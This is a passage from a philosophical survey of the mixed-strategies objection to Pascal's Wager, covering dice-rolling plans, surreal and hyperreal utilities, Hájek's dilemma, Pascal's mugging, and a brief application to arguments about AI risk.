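The comparison has force if you lose more utility with each roll. Suppose you lose 1 unit on the first roll of a six-sided die, and 20% more on each later roll than on the one before. You have a (5/6)^(n−1) chance of needing roll n, on which you lose (6/5)^(n−1) units, so every roll adds exactly 1 unit to the expected loss from continuing until you believe, and the total is infinite. The expected utility of the plan is then ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, even though each single roll has a finite loss and infinite expected utility. Common sense favors believing at once to avoid these losses, but Pascal's rule can't rank that above the plan, because ∞ is neither greater nor less than an undefined quantity.

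Easwaran and Monton concede a weakness in taking mixed strategies out of game theory, where the idea originated. A penalty taker has a good reason to choose a side at random, since a predictable one is easier to stop, but nobody is trying to predict what you will do about God. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, examines several ways to justify choosing at random and finds it hard to make sense of the practice without facing difficult consequences. This worry doesn't clearly favour either side. The original objection depends only on the equal expected utilities, which follow from Pascal's arithmetic whether or not randomising is sensible. Monton's argument starts from the premise that the first roll was rational, so it would lose that premise if rolling were irrational, though Pascal would then have less need of the argument.

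### Still making up your mind

Hájek returned to the subject in *Reflections on Infinite Utility and Deliberation in Pascal's Wager* (2024), with an argument that does not rely on dice. As Hájek and Jackson summarise it, if you are deliberating about whether to wager for God and give some positive probability to deciding in favour, you already have infinite expected utility, so you might as well keep deliberating.

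One reply is that you have no such probability. Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi, and Yang Liu and Huw Price have argued that you cannot rationally assign probabilities to your own options while you deliberate about what to do. This view has some appeal, because what you will do is up to you, and predicting it seems a poor substitute for deciding. If they are right, your expected utility while you deliberate is undefined rather than infinite.

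Hájek rejects this view but argues that the Wager would be invalid even if it were true. To show that wagering for God has the greatest expected utility, Pascal would have to show that it has more than continuing to deliberate does. He cannot show this, because infinity does not exceed an undefined quantity.

This seems too quick, because the same reasoning would cause trouble for ordinary decisions. You can always go on deliberating about whether to take an umbrella, and if deliberating further has no defined expected utility, then taking the umbrella cannot have the greatest expected utility. But you can still rule out deliberating further, because it takes time and can't be worth more than the best of your options, whatever probabilities you might assign to them (unless you expect to learn something). The same argument helps Pascal less, because outright commitment is strictly better than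 further deliberation only if the probability you might give to committing yourself is zero. For any positive real probability, the two tie.

Monton's reply faces difficulties whether or not you can assign probabilities to your own decision while deliberating. Monton argues that after a miss, your expected utility is finite and you face the choice again. But facing the choice again means deliberating again. Your expected utility is then undefined if you can't assign probabilities to your decision, and already infinite before you roll the die if you can and you give belief any real chance. It is finite only if you are sure you will decide against both belief and another roll, in which case you are hardly still deliberating.

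## Ranking infinite prospects by their probability

Monton tries to answer the objection without changing Pascal's arithmetic. Other defenders of the Wager deny that a small chance of an infinite good is worth as much as a large chance of it. If they are right, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is worse than believing outright, even before the coin lands and whether or not the choice comes up again.

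### Schlesinger's rule

In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed that when two acts offer different probabilities of the same prize, or of equally valuable prizes, you should choose the act with the higher probability. Bartha points out that this is already a standard axiom of decision theory for finite prizes. Schlesinger extends it to infinite ones.

Askell (2012), in *Common objections to Pascal’s wager*, defends a similar principle by imagining two doors at the gates of heaven. Door A leads straight in, while door B gives you a one-in-a-billion chance of getting in and otherwise you are annihilated. If you prefer door A even slightly, you don't really think that every chance of heaven is equally good. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, describe two heavens that are equally pleasant at every moment. You have a 0.000001 chance of reaching the first and a 0.999999 chance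 of reaching the second. They think it is clear that you should prefer the second, and this seems right.

The rule also covers cases that Monton's argument leaves open. An atheist who plans to believe in 50 years might die first, so waiting offers a lower chance of salvation than believing now. Someone should try to believe if trying makes them more likely to come to believe.

As Hájek and Jackson say, however, the rule is a further premise. Adding it may produce a good argument, but the original remains invalid. They also ask what the options now are, since Pascal's table has only two. Doing whatever makes you most likely to wager for God could mean trying to believe, intending to, or something else, and it could be very demanding. If joining a monastery and dropping your sceptical friends would raise your chance of salvation by one in a billion, the rule would require you to do it, because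 no finite loss can outweigh even that small a gain.

Neiva argues in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities* that the rule fails for people who have no exact probability for God's existence. Suppose yours is between 0.1 and 0.4. Outright belief then gives you a chance of salvation between 0.1 and 0.4, and a coin toss gives you one between 0.05 and 0.2. The ranges overlap, and Neiva sees no principled way to pick a number from each. But you don't need to pick numbers to compare these two options, because the toss halves whatever probability you start from, so outright belief is always more likely to bring salvation. Neiva's worry is more serious when you compare two different gods, because their probabilities could vary independently.

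Bartha reports the more basic complaint that the rule is ad hoc unless it belongs to a general account of rational preference. Utilities are supposed to represent what a person prefers. If two acts have an expected utility of ∞ and you should still prefer one, then ∞ is a poor measure of how good they are. This suggests replacing ∞ rather than keeping it and adding a rule.

### Infinite numbers that can be halved

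John Conway's surreal numbers include all the real numbers, infinite numbers such as ω, and infinitesimals such as 1/ω. Although ω is larger than every real number, the ordinary rules of algebra apply to it. Half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω − ω is 0.

One of Hájek's reformulations in the 2003 paper replaces ∞ in the table with ω. Suppose you give God's existence a probability of 0.01, a religious life is worth −100 units if God does not exist, and wagering against God is worth nothing either way. The expected utilities are then as follows.

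| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 0.01ω − 99 |
| Coin | 0.005ω − 49.5 |
| Die | about 0.0017ω − 16.5 |
| Million-ticket lottery | 0.00000001ω − about 0.0001 |
| Wager against God outright | 0 |

The tie is gone. Outright belief beats the coin toss by 0.005ω − 49.5, which is itself infinite. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal’s Wager*, shows that this does not depend on the particular finite utilities. If a mixed strategy gives you a chance q of wagering for God, outright belief is better by

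(1 − q) × [p × (ω − f₁) + (1 − p) × (f₂ − f₃)].

The term containing ω is infinite and the other is finite, so the total is positive as long as neither p nor 1 − q is zero or infinitesimal. Even the lottery ticket is infinitely better than wagering against God, so Pascal can still conclude that any ordinary chance of salvation outweighs any finite loss. But if p were 1/ω, the reward would add only 1 unit to the expected utility, and a religious life that meant giving up 100 units would not be worth it.

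Surreal utilities would also help with the last step of Monton's argument, from "you will end up believing" to "believe now". With ∞, subtracting the utility lost on repeated tosses changes nothing. With ω, someone who expects to lose 2 units on tosses before believing has an expected utility of 0.01ω − 101, against 0.01ω − 99 for believing at once. But with surreal utilities Monton's argument is unnecessary, because a single toss already ranks below belief.

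A defender of the Wager can easily put ω in the table, but also needs a reason to maximise expected utility when some utilities are infinite. The usual reason is a representation theorem, by which anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising the expected value of some set of utilities. Pascal's preferences violate one of these conditions, continuity. It requires that if you prefer salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good to you as the $1. There is no such gamble for Pascal, because he prefers any real chance of salvation to $1, and $1 to a gamble with no chance of salvation.

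In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) prove a version of the theorem in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal. If $1 is worth 1 unit and salvation is worth ω, then a 1/ω chance of salvation is exactly as good as $1, and continuity is satisfied. The preference for a larger chance of salvation then follows from the general theory, without Schlesinger's extra rule.

This requires preferences about infinitesimal chances. To make sense of such preferences, Chen and Rubio give the example of Rene, who is offered a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets and a $10 prize. Rene would rather have the ticket than not, but would not pay any money for it. The ticket must be worth more than nothing and less than every positive sum, so Rene's probability of winning is infinitesimal. However, their theory covers only decisions with finitely many possible states,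 so it does not yet apply to an endless series of dice.

Chen and Rubio think that surreal utilities do not save the Wager, because if rival gods each offer ω to their own followers, the god you should follow depends on how probable you think each one is.

### Using ratios instead

Bartha defines infinite value through preferences between gambles instead of assigning salvation a number. He measures how good one outcome is relative to another, using a third, worse outcome as the baseline. Salvation is infinitely good relative to a happy earthly life if you would give up that life for any chance of salvation, however small, even though you would get the baseline outcome if you lost.

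Salvation counts as 1 when measured relative to itself, and every earthly outcome counts as 0 relative to salvation. You can still compare earthly outcomes by measuring them relative to one another. If the probability that God exists is 0.01, outright belief is worth 0.01 and tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is worth 0.005. Bartha regards this method as a systematic way to build Schlesinger's rule into decision theory.

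Jackson and Rogers use a different kind of ratio. They assume that nobody can enjoy infinite happiness in a single moment, so an infinite reward must be a finite amount of happiness each day forever. Suppose one heaven provides 1 unit a day and another provides 100. After n days, the totals are n and 100n, so the ratio is always 1 to 100. You can include probabilities by multiplying each heaven's daily amount by the probability of getting it.

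In Jackson and Rogers's main example, Peter gives atheism a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among seven religious worldviews. Atheism has the highest expected utility over 100 years but the lowest over 10,000. In the long run, the best choice is Islam, largely because the example assigns it an especially painful hell, even though Peter gives it a probability of only 0.03. Converting to Islam is then worth 1.5 units a year, and remaining an atheist is worth 0.6 because one of the worldviews sends everyone to heaven. A coin toss between them is therefore worth 1.05, which is 0.45 less than conversion and so ranks below it, as Jackson and Rogers say it should.

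### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek argued in 2003 that no reformulation of this sort could give Pascal everything he wanted. The argument has three premises:

1. If multiplying the utility of salvation by a positive probability leaves it unchanged, mixed strategies tie with outright belief, and the Wager is invalid.
2. If multiplying it by a probability below 1 reduces it, then a greater utility is possible.
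3. For Pascal, salvation is the best thing possible, so no greater utility is possible.

It follows that every way of representing salvation either makes the Wager invalid or misrepresents what Pascal thought salvation was. Surreal numbers illustrate the second premise. If salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 is slightly better, and ω² is ω times as good. This could matter even to someone with no interest in Pascal's theology because, as Neiva notes, a rival god might offer a larger surreal reward. One chance in a billion of ω² is worth more than a 99% chance of ω, so an improbable god who offered a large enough reward would be the better bet.

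Chen and Rubio reject the second premise because utility scales, like temperature scales, are partly arbitrary. You could just as well give an apple a utility of ω and salvation a utility of ω². The existence of a larger number does not show that anything is better than salvation. Bartha similarly holds that if you only compare outcomes with one another, you can consistently suppose that nothing is better than salvation.

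These replies show that salvation could be the best outcome there is. They do not fully capture Pascal's remark that adding a unit to infinity changes nothing, because with surreal utilities, salvation preceded by a good lunch is better than salvation alone. Hájek treats the two ideas as going together, but one can hold without the other. On Jackson and Rogers's method, a bonus of 50 units on the first day makes no difference in the long run, since (100n + 50)/100n approaches 1, yet a heaven with 200 units a day would still be twice as good as one with 100.

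Jackson and Rogers are willing to give up the third premise. They regard the possibility of something better than salvation as a problem for Pascal's theology rather than for the reformulated Wager. They find the claim that salvation is the best thing possible much less plausible than the claim that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance. Anyone asking whether to wager, rather than what Pascal believed, should probably agree.

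Herzberg tries to keep both. Herzberg's main system uses hyperreal numbers, another extension of the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal members, and like the surreals they have no largest number. But Herzberg also constructs a smaller system with a greatest value, I, for salvation. It contains the real numbers and a value qI for every q above 0 and up to 1. Two rules do most of the work:

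- Adding a real number to qI leaves it unchanged.
- If q is less than r, then qI is less than rI.

With p = 0.01, outright belief is worth 0.01I and tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is worth 0.005I, so outright belief is better. Yet nothing is greater than I, and adding a finite good such as a lunch leaves it unchanged. Hájek thought this combination impossible, so the second premise is false as a claim about mathematics.

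The drawback is that finite goods stop mattering whenever salvation is possible. Suppose a coin toss gives you salvation on heads. In one version you get $100 on tails, and in the other you get nothing. Both versions are worth 0.5I, although the first is plainly better. Herzberg's theorem justifying these utilities therefore applies only to someone who is indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation, and few people are. Herzberg also doubts that Pascal's theology needs such a model, because Christian tradition includes different ranks in heaven and a saved person might still be happier if loved ones were saved too.

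Another of Hájek's reformulations, already in the 2003 paper, gives salvation a very large finite utility. Hájek and Jackson explain that Pascal has only finitely many readers, so among the readers who give God's existence a positive probability, some probability is the lowest. If it is one in a trillion, and a religious life is 100 units worse than a secular one when God does not exist, any reward above about 100 trillion units is enough to persuade them all. Tossing a coin is then clearly worse than believing, but salvation is no longer infinite.

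A later version, from Hájek's 2018 paper, gives damnation a utility of −∞. Salvation can then have the highest finite utility there is and be the best thing possible. A coin toss leaves some chance of damnation, so its expected utility is −∞, while that of outright belief is not. Hájek and Jackson object that Pascal thought God's justice towards the damned less vast than God's mercy. Another difficulty mirrors the broad claim. If a person who sets out to believe has any chance of losing faith and being damned, then outright belief also has an expected utility of −∞, and all the options tie again.

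### Infinite stakes and very large ones

"Pascal's Revenge" argues that the ties also affect someone who thinks Pascal's premises are probably false. A doctor might offer you two treatments, one that cures 90% of patients and one that cures 10%. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that Pascal was right, and some small chance that you will come to believe in God after either treatment, both treatments have infinite expected utility, so you have no reason to choose the better one.

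Ranking infinite prospects by their probability breaks the tie, but not necessarily for the right reason. The better treatment might rank higher because it gives you more years in which to convert, or lower if serious illness tends to make people religious. The cure rates would matter in their own right only if both treatments gave you exactly the same chance of salvation. Jackson and Rogers accept that finite considerations only break ties between infinite ones. Askell thinks this priority is hard to escape by being sceptical, because even a small doubt about a principle that excludes infinite values is enough to make them count again.

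Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom developed, shows that enormous finite stakes can cause trouble even when no options tie in expected value. A mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal thinks the promise has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being true, so its expected value is 100 days. Handing over the wallet therefore has an expected gain of 99 days, while tossing a coin to decide has an expected gain of 49.5. Because the coin toss is worse than handing over the wallet, the mixed-strategies objection does not apply, and anyone who wants to keep the wallet needs a different objection. Jackson and Rogers suggest that your confidence in the mugger should fall as the promises grow.

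The same distinction matters for arguments about artificial intelligence. Hájek and Jackson describe a 2020 article in which Derek Leben argues that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because there is a chance of an infinite loss. With ordinary ∞, this argument has the same problem as the Wager. If someone might break a ban and cause the same loss, then banning AI and building it as fast as possible both have an expected utility of −∞. An argument based on a very large finite loss, such as the deaths of everyone alive, does not have this problem, since halving the risk halves the expected loss. Nor is it a case of Pascal's mugging unless the probability of the loss is tiny.

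Some philosophers, including Monton in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), respond to the mugger by ignoring very small probabilities. This would also excuse an atheist who thinks God's existence sufficiently improbable, and it would rule out mixed strategies that depend on meteors tunnelling through mountains, but not the coin toss. It also raises the question of whether to assess each act separately or a whole plan. Suppose you ignore any chance below one in a billion, and you give God's existence a probability of 0.01. A single roll of a billion-sided die offers one chance in 100 billion of salvation, so you can ignore it. But a plan to roll the die every week for 50 years offers about one chance in 38 million, so you can't ignore the plan even though you could ignore each roll.
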